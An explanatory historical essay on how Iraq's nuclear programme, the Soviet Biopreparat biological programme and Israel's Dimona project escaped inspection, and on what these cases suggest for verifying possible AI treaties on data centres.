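# Covert weapons programmes that escaped inspection, and what they teach about finding hidden dual-use facilities

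## The three programmes and the inspections they faced

A covert weapons programme is a state's secret effort to build weapons that it has promised not to build, or has told other governments it is not building. Inspection is one defence against such programmes. Foreign or international officials visit laboratories, reactors and factories and compare what they find with what the host has told them. Iraq, the Soviet Union and Israel each ran a large secret programme during the Cold War, and each hid the essential part of it from inspectors, visitors or treaty partners for years. The discovery of the Iraqi programme in 1991 led governments to change much of how nuclear inspections were done.

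Researchers have recently returned to this history because an international agreement on artificial intelligence would need somebody to check what large data centres are doing. The same chips and buildings can serve both work that the agreement might permit and work that it might forbid. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, both look to older arms control for guidance. Its value as a guide depends on what the inspectors in each case had the right to see.

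| | Iraq | Soviet Union | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Nuclear | Biological | Nuclear |
| Dates | Early 1980s to 1991 | As a treaty violation, 1975 to about 1992 | Late 1950s to 1967, when it assembled its first devices |
| Scale | Uranium enrichment, small-scale plutonium separation and a weapon design centre, across several sites | Tens of thousands of staff, by former officials' accounts, in military and nominally civilian institutes | One main complex near Dimona, with a reactor and a plutonium separation plant |
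| What was forbidden | Making nuclear weapons; keeping any nuclear material off the books | Developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons | Nothing by treaty; Israel had assured the United States that the reactor was peaceful |
| Who could inspect | International inspectors, in practice at declared facilities | Nobody | US scientists, by invitation |
| When it came out | 1991, after the Gulf War | 1989 to 1992, through defectors | The reactor in December 1960; the inside of the weapons plant in 1986 |

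### A treaty with inspectors, a treaty without, and no treaty

People often cite the three cases together as failures of inspection. Only Iraq's fits that description without qualification.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy, and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations. Iraq's inspections were set out in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha while a weapons programme went on partly in other buildings there. The programme went undetected for a decade, according to *Timeline Iraq*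 (2004) by Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office.

The Soviet Union broke a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The convention bans a whole class of weapon but has no inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues note that its members deal with suspected violations through consultation and cooperation, with no formal process for inspection. A member that suspects another may also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Soviet Union held a veto there. The Soviet programme therefore does not prove that inspections fail, because the convention had no inspectors. British and American teams did visit some Soviet laboratories from 1991, but under separate political arrangements. Compliance and verification were still among the subjects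 before the convention's working group in August 2026, with five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

Israel never joined the NPT and could not have broken it while developing its first nuclear devices, because the treaty opened for signature only in 1968. An article excerpted on the history site Bunk says Israel secretly assembled those devices on the eve of the June 1967 war. Israel did, however, deceive its ally, the United States. In December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor under construction at Dimona was for peaceful purposes only. The following month he agreed to let American scientists see it, provided that nothing leaked. The first visit took place in May 1961, and the National Security Archive, a Washington institute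 that publishes declassified records, has released reports on later ones from 1965, 1966 and 1967. No treaty gave the visitors a right of access, so they depended on Israel for when they could come and what they could see. If they were unsatisfied, they could only tell Washington, which then had to decide whether to confront Israel.

### Why the same plant can serve both purposes

Three industrial processes recur throughout these histories, and all of them have ordinary civilian uses.

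Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. The machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons, because reaching the higher grade takes more of the same process.

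The other route to a bomb uses plutonium made in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium, and the leftover uranium, from the radioactive waste in used fuel. Some countries do it to recycle the plutonium into new fuel.

Fermentation is far more common than either. Technicians grow microorganisms in a closed tank of nutrients, at a controlled temperature, to make vaccines, antibiotics, enzymes or beer. The same kind of tank can also grow microbes that cause disease.

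A facility is dual-use when its equipment can serve both permitted civilian work and forbidden work. Inspectors therefore need to know what the machines process, in what quantity and for whom, as well as what the machines are. The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention already reflected this in 1969. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation), it banned agents in types and quantities that had no peaceful justification. This legal test is sensible but hard to apply in a factory, because somebody has to decide how much of a given microbe a vaccine maker needs.

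How ambiguous a plant is also depends on the country it is in. A fermentation hall has dozens of innocent explanations in any country with a drug industry, but a plutonium separation plant had very few in Israel in 1960 because the country had no nuclear power stations to supply with recycled fuel. US intelligence analysts drew the inference at once, stating in a December 1960 report that Dimona would include such a plant and was weapons-related (Burr and Cohen, 2024, *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*). As far as the declassified record shows, later American reports treated the matter as unsettled until the late 1960s.

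Inspectors can account for nuclear material more easily than microbes because it does not multiply, whereas a few living cells can grow to fill a tank. A plant cannot turn out more uranium than went into it, and although reactors do create plutonium, physicists can calculate roughly how much. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. These properties allowed the nuclear inspectorate to build its whole system on accounting for material.

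### What nuclear safeguards checked before 1991

All comprehensive safeguards agreements follow one IAEA model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Their stated objective is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, currently 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

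The procedure starts when the state sends the agency an initial report of all its nuclear material covered by the agreement, together with design information on its facilities. Facilities reported this way are called declared facilities. They are divided into accounting zones called material balance areas, and the operator records what enters and leaves each zone. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports and make their own measurements. They may also use seals and surveillance equipment. At the end of each period, the agency states how much material it cannot account for in each zone and how accurate that figure is. An unreported plant has no zone, so this procedure would never produce a figure for it.

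Routine inspections gave inspectors access only to the records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance with the state. The model text limits routine inspection of a reactor to one sixth of a person-year annually. It requires at least 24 hours' notice for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for most others, although the agency could make some routine visits without warning. A state could also reject individual inspectors, and the agency then had to propose others.

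The system focused on declared material partly because its negotiators did not want it to hamper civilian industry. They wrote that aim into the text, along with a rule that the agency should ask only for the minimum information it needed. The focus also made technical sense because, as Baker points out, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. The agency's estimates of how long the remaining steps take support this. If every other part of a weapon were ready, a state would need about 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

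Another reason was a general conviction, as Baute recalls it, that states which had joined the NPT would keep their word, so the agency only had to verify what they had declared. This seems the weakest of the reasons, because a state that means to cheat has no motive to do it where inspectors are counting if it can afford to build somewhere else.

People who worked inside the system disagreed about whether the law itself confined inspectors to declared sites. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* quotes Americans who had recently served as IAEA inspectors and who said publicly that inspectors could examine only facilities Iraq had declared. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency for 28 years, calls that belief ill-founded in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Rockwood was defending a former employer's authority and is hardly neutral,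 but the wording supports Rockwood's view. The model text gives the agency "the right and obligation" to ensure safeguards on *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities, and its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to material that the state had reported.

Still, the former inspectors described their work accurately. For two decades, the agency had a duty to cover everything, but its staff routinely visited only places on a list. It had the legal power to seek a special inspection of additional locations, but this required consultation and the state's agreement. If the state refused, the dispute went to the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member governments. Rockwood concedes that the agreements gave inspectors few tools for finding undeclared material.

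### Correctness and completeness

Since 1991 inspectors have used two terms for the two halves of that duty. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state reported it, in the amounts reported, and none of it has gone to weapons. It is complete if the state declared everything it should have. Suppose a government reports ten fuel assemblies at a research reactor, and inspectors count ten. The declaration is correct. But if there is an unreported second reactor in another province, the declaration is also incomplete, and recounting the assemblies at the first reactor will not reveal the second.

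Inspectors can check correctness by taking measurements at a known address, but to check completeness they have to search a whole country for something that may not be there, and that search never quite ends. Hans Blix, the agency's director general at the time, told the Board in the 1990s that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. He also compared an agency that looked only at declared sites to a person hunting for a lost key under a street lamp who, when asked whether the key had fallen there, replied, "No, but it's easier to look here." The best an inspectorate can do is look for the signs that a hidden programme would probably leave, and report how thoroughly it searched.

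Iraq both built facilities it never declared and misused ones it had declared. According to the IAEA's record of its 1991 General Conference, the Australian delegate reported undeclared production and separation of plutonium inside safeguarded facilities, a matter of "special concern" because inspectors had been visiting them all along.

The agency still reports the two findings separately. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. It could conclude this only for declared material in 61 others, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed there.

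### The programmes nobody found

All evidence about hidden programmes comes from those that eventually came to light. If ten states had run secret programmes since 1970 and five had come to light, historians would know of five, just as they would if there had only ever been five. Nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing the total number of programmes, which is unknown.

Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems in wide use have had "zero known major failures", and that the programmes missed by the weaker pre-1991 safeguards were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Both findings may well be right, but they are based only on known programmes, so a programme that remains secret could not have changed either of them.

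At the same 1991 conference, the Australian delegate called Iraq's deliberate violation of its safeguards agreement the first and only such case in the history of the NPT. By June 1992, however, the Board was considering a report that Romania's former regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. Inspectors had not detected this and learned of it from the government that replaced the regime.

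Programmes that were never discovered probably differ from the known ones. Iraq's programme was opened up only because the country lost a war, and the Soviet one was exposed by defectors. A small programme in a country that stayed at peace and whose scientists did not defect would have been much more likely to leave no trace in the literature. The known cases therefore probably make hidden programmes look larger, and exposure by insiders more common, than they really are. This distortion is likely to be worse for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a state that finishes a nuclear weapon often tests it or lets its rivals suspect it, while a stock of microbes can be destroyed within hours.

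None of this justifies assuming that a hidden programme exists wherever inspectors have found nothing. Inspections in Iraq stopped in December 1998 for almost four years. Baute writes that during this gap people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value. When inspectors returned, they carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. On 7 March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but asked for more time to finish the work. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found nothing to contradict the agency's assessment.

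## Building outside the declared sites: Iraq's nuclear programme to 1991

In 1976 Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from France for its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. The reactor, known as Osirak, would have run under IAEA inspection. Israel was convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons, and bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start.

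What Iraq intended to do with Osirak is still unclear. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led much of the later programme, repeatedly told inspectors that Iraq had followed every safeguards rule at the reactor. He also told them that the secret enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack, according to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. This account suits Iraq because it presents the weapons programme as a response to the attack. But Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment before the raid, and in 1979 they calculated that Osirak could yield up to 2 kg of plutonium a year. Israeli estimates were about four times as high, or roughly one significant quantity a year.

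The raid did change how Iraq worked. Afterwards, the leadership decided to pursue enrichment and to keep any work outside safeguards strictly secret. Iraq says it did not formally decide to build weapons until 1988, with the first due in the summer of 1991. By then the programme was very large. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992), who both served on the 1991 inspection teams, put the value of its equipment and labour at perhaps $5–10 billion, and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. These figures are rough, and Albright suggests that only a few hundred people really mattered to the programme.

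### An old way to enrich uranium

Iraqi planners compared enrichment methods in 1981 and judged the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium gas by weight, too difficult for them at that time. They instead chose electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than uranium-238, so its path bends more sharply, and a collector placed on that path catches it.

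The United States used such machines, which it called calutrons, to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed nearly 25,000 people at its peak in 1945. After the war, the US government stopped using the method for weapons work because it was slow and costly and used enormous amounts of electricity. It then declassified much of the technology.

Those drawbacks mattered less in Iraq, which had cheap and often idle hydroelectric power and did not need to make a profit. The method also appealed to Iraq for reasons that would not have applied to a richer state. The literature was openly available, the main equipment was not on any export control list, and the big, static machines suited engineers with little experience of precision manufacture. Iraq also worked on four other enrichment methods, including the centrifuge from about 1987, but electromagnetic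 separation remained its main effort.

### The inspected quarter of Tuwaitha

Iraq developed the separators at Tuwaitha while IAEA inspectors were visiting the site twice a year. The inspections covered two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the agency's Iraq team.

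Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, describes the pre-war visits in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American national laboratory. Inspectors went under heavy escort to two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, which Iraq had built to protect against air attack, blocked their view of everything else. Behind the banks was a newer research area that no inspector had entered. The Washington Institute quotes Perricos as saying that "Iraq did most of its clandestine development work" there. Separators in one of the undeclared buildings enriched uranium from the spring of 1988.

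Iraq planned to carry out production elsewhere, and in April 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to build a complex at Tarmiya, on the Tigris about 45 km north of Baghdad, with room for 90 separators. Eight were running when the war began. The site lacked the air defences and multiple fences that usually mark a valuable facility, but the whole surrounding district was a military exclusion zone. The site's power lines ran underground to conceal how much electricity it used.

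Iraqi builders then reused the Tarmiya plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, some 200 km north-west of Baghdad, without foreign contractors. If an enemy found and destroyed Tarmiya, the second plant might survive. Ash Sharqat was 80 to 90 per cent built in January 1991 but had no separators.

Iraq based its bomb design work at Al Atheer, about 65 km south of Baghdad, which it described as a centre for producing materials. Allied intelligence agencies failed to recognise the site's importance, and aircraft bombed it only lightly, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Inspectors Find Secret Iraqi Center*. Al Furat, where Iraq intended to build centrifuges, was not bombed at all because American planners took it for a general industrial plant, as the Pentagon admitted in Reuters' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

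### Buying the parts

The electromagnetic programme needed few things that any government controlled. For example, Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered the iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry in a crude form that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi plants machined them to their final shape. A finished magnet was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more than 50 tons. In 1990 a company in New York State shipped Iraq four high-voltage power supplies, which US Customs had approved without review. A year earlier, however, customs officers had grown suspicious of an Iraqi order for 27 large vacuum pumps and seized the shipment. Albright and Hibbs (1991) report both cases in *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*.

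Davis and Kay reasonably leave open whether the number of such purchases should have raised questions. One power supply could go to any physics laboratory, so to notice a pattern an analyst would have had to compare many orders from several countries.

For centrifuges, exporting countries did control the special steel, the carbon-fibre rotors and the machines for making them, but Iraq obtained these through intermediaries. It also had help from German centrifuge experts between 1988 and 1990. Much of what inspectors later found was general-purpose machinery, but it had come with fittings made for one job. An electron-beam welder, for instance, had a special feature for holding rotor tubes. The IAEA concluded in its report on the eighth inspection, which Davis and Kay quote, that these fixtures "remove most doubt as to the intended uses". It said some manufacturers might not have known that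 Iraq was the customer, but the intermediaries certainly had.

Some of Iraq's buying came to light before the war. In early 1990, Western governments uncovered and stopped attempts to buy centrifuge parts, and at about the same time a sting operation at Heathrow airport caught a consignment of capacitors well suited to firing a bomb's detonators. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991) describes the capacitors as probably the first direct evidence that Iraq was designing a weapon. By then Iraq had been enriching uranium for two years.

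### The discovery, April to October 1991

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors rights that no treaty had given them. Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and the facilities connected with it. It also allowed the IAEA to inspect on site. A new body, the UN Special Commission, could name further sites for inspection, and it passed on intelligence from member governments. The IAEA's Iraq team began with a leader, three professionals and two clerks.

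Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, denied that it had any weapons-usable material. Its second, on 27 April, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant at Al Qaim that recovered uranium from phosphate ore. It omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and every centrifuge site, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of IAEA reports. The United States could hardly have supplied the missing sites. On 24 April the chairman of the intelligence committee was due to tell Congress that in 1989–90 American analysts had known of only two nuclear locations in Iraq, Tuwaitha and Al Qaim. The declassified text of the briefing does not mention electromagnetic separation.

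The first inspection team arrived on 14 May. Iraqi staff helped it find the declared reactor fuel, which they had moved out of Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried on farmland, but they gave no such help with the rest of the site. Somebody had stripped the suspect buildings of equipment, damaged some of them further after the air raids, and covered the traces with rubble from elsewhere.

Iraq said the Tarmiya site was for making transformers, but inspectors noticed a huge electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets that did not fit that explanation. Perricos recalls that the group still came back saying it was a chemical plant with no nuclear connection. A veteran of the wartime American programme then went through the group's photographs at the agency's offices in Vienna and sorted them into two piles, one showing a large hall for the first stage of enrichment and the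 other a smaller hall for the second. The veteran said this was the typical arrangement at Oak Ridge.

Further information came from an Iraqi who drove up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq in May 1991 and asked for asylum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991). Early press reports called him a senior scientist, but Albright and Hibbs describe a young electrical engineer, trained abroad, who had gone home in May 1990 to get his family out and had been pressed into the secret programme. He told American officials about the electromagnetic effort. Their analysts had known nothing about it for certain, although particles on released hostages had already given them some sign of it.

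The defector was right about the sites. Newspapers also attributed to him the claim that Iraq had made 40 kg of highly enriched uranium, which was badly wrong. One official told Albright and Hibbs that he had "no first-hand knowledge" of quantities, and compared him to an assembly-line worker who fits one component and says how fast the car will go. Inspectors estimated in July that Iraq could have made at most 3 kg. According to the agency's later reports, there was no sign that it had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

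Meanwhile, reconnaissance photographs had shown Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. A second team set out to find them:

- On 23 June it reached a military site at Abu Gharaib, where Iraqi guards refused to let it in. Inspectors photographed crates through the fence and could hear heavy equipment moving inside. When Iraq opened the gates three days later, the place was empty.
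- On 28 June the team went without notice to a military compound at Fallujah. The guards again refused entry but let some members climb a water tower, from which they saw a convoy of perhaps a hundred trucks leaving by the back.
- Other inspectors drove some 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed its load. Iraqis fired shots and stopped them, but the inspectors kept the film. The discs were parts of separator magnets.

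Iraq had at least six hours' warning of each earlier attempt. Davis and Kay believe Fallujah was the first successful no-notice inspection anywhere.

On 7 July, under threat of stronger sanctions, Iraq declared electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment programmes. It still insisted that all three were civilian and that it had complied with the NPT. Iraq also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Inspectors found Ash Sharqat a week later, and on 18 July the IAEA's Board condemned Iraq for breaking its safeguards agreement.

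Documents proved that the programme's purpose was to build a bomb. Iraq, which called the programme Petrochemical-3, had been moving its records ahead of the inspectors. Intelligence pointed the agency to two buildings in central Baghdad, one across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. In the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), a senior Pentagon official credited a more recent defector with identifying the exact room.

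A team of 45 led by Kay entered the first building at dawn on 23 September and found reports on weapon design. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours, and Iraq later said they had removed those on the weapon itself. Inspectors had already secured some of them. At the second building the next day, the team refused to hand over the papers it had found. Iraq held the team in the car park for four days, in front of television cameras, while inspectors read documents to their headquarters over the telephone. The two sides agreed that each could copy the papers, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna. In mid-October Iraq admitted to research on weapons, and on 21 October it conceded that it had built Al Atheer partly for that work.

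### How close Iraq came

Inspectors and analysts have given very different estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb, partly because they were measuring different things. Shortly after the car-park standoff, Kay told reporters that Iraq would have had enough uranium for a bomb within 12 to 18 months (Los Angeles Times, 1991). His 1992 article with Davis gave a longer range.

| Estimate | What it measured | Result |
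|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, November 1989 | A nuclear device, with foreign technical help | Mid-to-late 1990s |
| Kay, October 1991 | Enough enriched uranium for one bomb | 12–18 months |
| Davis and Kay, July 1992 | Enough material for a bomb | 18–30 months |
| Albright, 1997, revised 2002 | First 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium from Tarmiya | 1992 or mid-1993 at the earliest, depending on the uranium fed in; probably at least a year or two later |
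| Albright, 1997, revised 2002 | One explosive device made from reactor fuel | Mid or late 1991 |

For Tarmiya, Albright's longer estimate is the most convincing because it draws on the monthly progress reports that inspectors seized in September 1991. The separators broke down constantly. Earlier calculations had assumed that they would work as designed, and Jaffar had encouraged inspectors to think that most of the problems were solved. In November 1990, their best month, the eight separators at Tarmiya made about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, roughly 5 per cent of the designed output. Tarmiya's total output contained about 27 grams of uranium-235, a thousandth of a significant quantity, and none of the uranium was highly enriched.

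One Iraqi scientist told the Associated Press (2003) that the whole effort had been "like building sand castles", and another, Imad Khadduri, wrote that the programme's chief had grossly exaggerated its output to Saddam Hussein. Both gave their accounts after the 2003 invasion and had some reason to play the programme down, but the production records support the claim about output.

Iraq's faster route to a bomb used material that inspectors already knew about. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet reactor fuel, all of it under safeguards, and to build one bomb within six months. The programme was several months behind schedule when the bombing started, and it stayed secret until 1995, so Davis and Kay could not have taken it into account. Inspectors who counted this fuel twice a year might have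 discovered the loss only when the work was well advanced.

### Why nobody had found it earlier

Limited access is the usual first explanation for why inspectors missed the programme. Baute is very likely right that Iraq could not have carried on most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if the agency had already held the wider powers it obtained in 1997. But Iraq could have moved the work elsewhere. It had already moved its centrifuge group to the northern edge of Baghdad in 1987, apparently because of a quarrel between its scientists, and both production plants were far from any declared site.

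Governments also knew things they did not tell the agency. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that the United States knew, and the IAEA did not, that Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate. Western intelligence services had followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases so closely that in 1991 inspectors searched for machines by serial number. Kelley, later a deputy leader of the agency's Iraq team, adds that European newspapers had often discussed the centrifuge programme.

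The agency was partly to blame for this silence. Davis and Kay say that its directors had a policy against working with intelligence services and would probably have refused such information. Better intelligence sharing would have directed inspectors to the centrifuge programme, but not to the electromagnetic one, because no government seems to have known it existed.

That gap came from a wrong assumption about technology. American analysts had ruled out electromagnetic separation because it was slow and inefficient, and they looked for centrifuges instead. The first inspection team, in May 1991, also looked for centrifuges. Davis and Kay call this a major error, which the IAEA and independent experts also made.

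The analysts were largely right about the method, as Tarmiya's output shows, but they wrongly assumed that costs that had deterred the United States would also deter Iraq. A 1982 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had suggested that a country with plenty of cash, spare electricity and a large workforce might find the method attractive. Iraq was not among the 20 countries the report listed as having done research on it. The physicist André Gsponer says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he had worked out Iraq's intention in 1979, but he didn't write his report on it until 1995.

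Of the three causes, this one did most to protect the electromagnetic programme, and the events of May 1991 suggest that access alone would not have exposed it. The first team entered the newer part of Tuwaitha and saw huge magnets, which the Iraqis said were for physics experiments on other elements. The team also walked through Tarmiya without recognising the plant, and it took someone who had seen one before to identify it.

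Davis and Kay defend the prewar inspectors by arguing that their mandate covered only declared material. The IAEA had never used its power to seek a special inspection, and no member of the treaty had given it a reason to seek one in Iraq. Kay had been an IAEA official and so was partly defending colleagues, but the argument holds for Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and the hidden buildings at Tuwaitha.

Some of the undeclared work took place at a site the IAEA inspected. From 1988, Iraqi scientists used the safeguarded Soviet reactor at Tuwaitha to irradiate a fuel bundle that was supposed to be only a display model, and separated about 3 grams of plutonium from it. They obtained another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Six grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so by its own standard the IAEA had missed nothing important. But any undeclared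 plutonium would have been a reason to ask what was happening in the rest of Tuwaitha.

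## Hiding a programme inside a civilian industry: Biopreparat

Iraq kept its secret work in buildings that inspectors did not enter. The Soviet Union faced no inspections, but after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 it needed an innocent explanation for building new laboratories and fermentation plants. Its civilian microbiological industry provided that explanation, since it already made medicines, dietary supplements and single-cell protein, a foodstuff grown from microbes. In 1974 the government created Biopreparat within this industry. Biopreparat worked on drugs and vaccines, but it also did much of the research for a new generation of biological weapons and kept factories ready to make them in a war.

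### Who ran it

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. By the 1970s the Defence Ministry had three institutes for this work, in Kirov, Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad), and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. But the programme had made little progress in the late 1960s, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits the programme's revival mainly to Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

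Ovchinnikov seems to have wanted laboratories more than weapons. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected Mendelian inheritance, and the military was the surest source of money to catch up. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody in the Party would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Whether or not he said it, most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and the historian Milton Leitenberg interviewed considered him the decisive figure. If they are right, the cover story was partly true from the start, because some of Biopreparat's founders wanted a modern biotechnology industry.

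Historians date Biopreparat's founding differently, probably because it took several steps. Zilinskas describes a top-secret 1971 decree ordering its creation, while *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) cites a 1973 decree. On 24 April 1974, the agency that ran the microbiological industry issued the order setting up Biopreparat. Two months later, Biopreparat took over existing factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

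Biopreparat formally answered to that civilian agency, but Bozheyeva and colleagues show that the Defence Ministry paid for it and that its head was a lieutenant general. The 15th Directorate, the military office responsible for biological weapons, supervised Biopreparat's institutes and coordinated their work with that of the ministry's own institutes. The two systems also exchanged people. After a 1979 accident at the Sverdlovsk institute killed people living nearby, the military moved specialists and equipment from there to a new Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

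Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000, but they count all employees, including those who made ordinary medicines. FAS's *Biopreparat* divides the staff about evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes". Another estimate is that only about 15 per cent of the weapons institutes' work was civilian. The two figures are hard to compare because an antidote can be used by a hospital, an army that expects to be attacked, or an army that plans to attack.

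The headcount is also a poor guide to what the Soviet military could have used. All the agents it stockpiled came from the older programme. The genetically altered agents, Biopreparat's main purpose, had completed testing and were ready by 1990, but the Soviet Union never stockpiled them.

### Three accounts of the same job

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and each Biopreparat institute had more than one. Local people and ordinary employees heard that the institute did civilian research. A smaller group heard that it was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance, known as F, learned that its purpose was to build weapons. At Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

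The second story probably did more to protect the secret than the first. It explained everything that seemed odd in a civilian laboratory, such as the guards, the sealed rooms and the ban on talking about work. An employee who heard it would also have felt trusted with the truth, and had little reason to suspect that more was hidden. The story was also partly true, since Soviet institutes often did defensive and offensive research side by side.

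Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, about a supposed American weapons programme. Many Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty banning biological weapons. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but left out the articles containing the ban. Igor Domaradskij, one of Biopreparat's founders, thought that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for. He was probably right about the senior scientists, who had good reason to plead ignorance afterwards, but a technician who looked after the laboratory animals may well not have known.

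This arrangement would have made staff interviews, an ordinary inspection tool, less reliable. Dozens of employees could have sincerely said that they made vaccines, but their agreement would have shown only that they had been told the same story. The KGB also had two departments in each institute to control documents and contact with the outside world.

The programme also divided its work by site. NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* counts about 40 facilities under Biopreparat, many of which also did civilian work. One institute studied bacteria, another studied viruses, and a third, in Leningrad, studied the preparation of biological products. Stepnogorsk worked on manufacturing. The military kept the test site and made all decisions about how to use the weapons. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about those decisions. A visitor to any one institute would have found research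 with a plausible medical use.

### Factories waiting for a war

Biopreparat had factories that could start making weapons if a war approached, so it did not need large stockpiles in peacetime. According to the reference article *Soviet biological weapons program*, the military had set up covert dual-use plants before Biopreparat existed, inside pharmaceutical and microbiological enterprises at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Penza. These plants made civilian products and would have switched to military ones in an emergency. A map in *Biohazard*, the memoir of former Biopreparat deputy director Alibek, marks such reserve sites as ones "to be activated in time of war".

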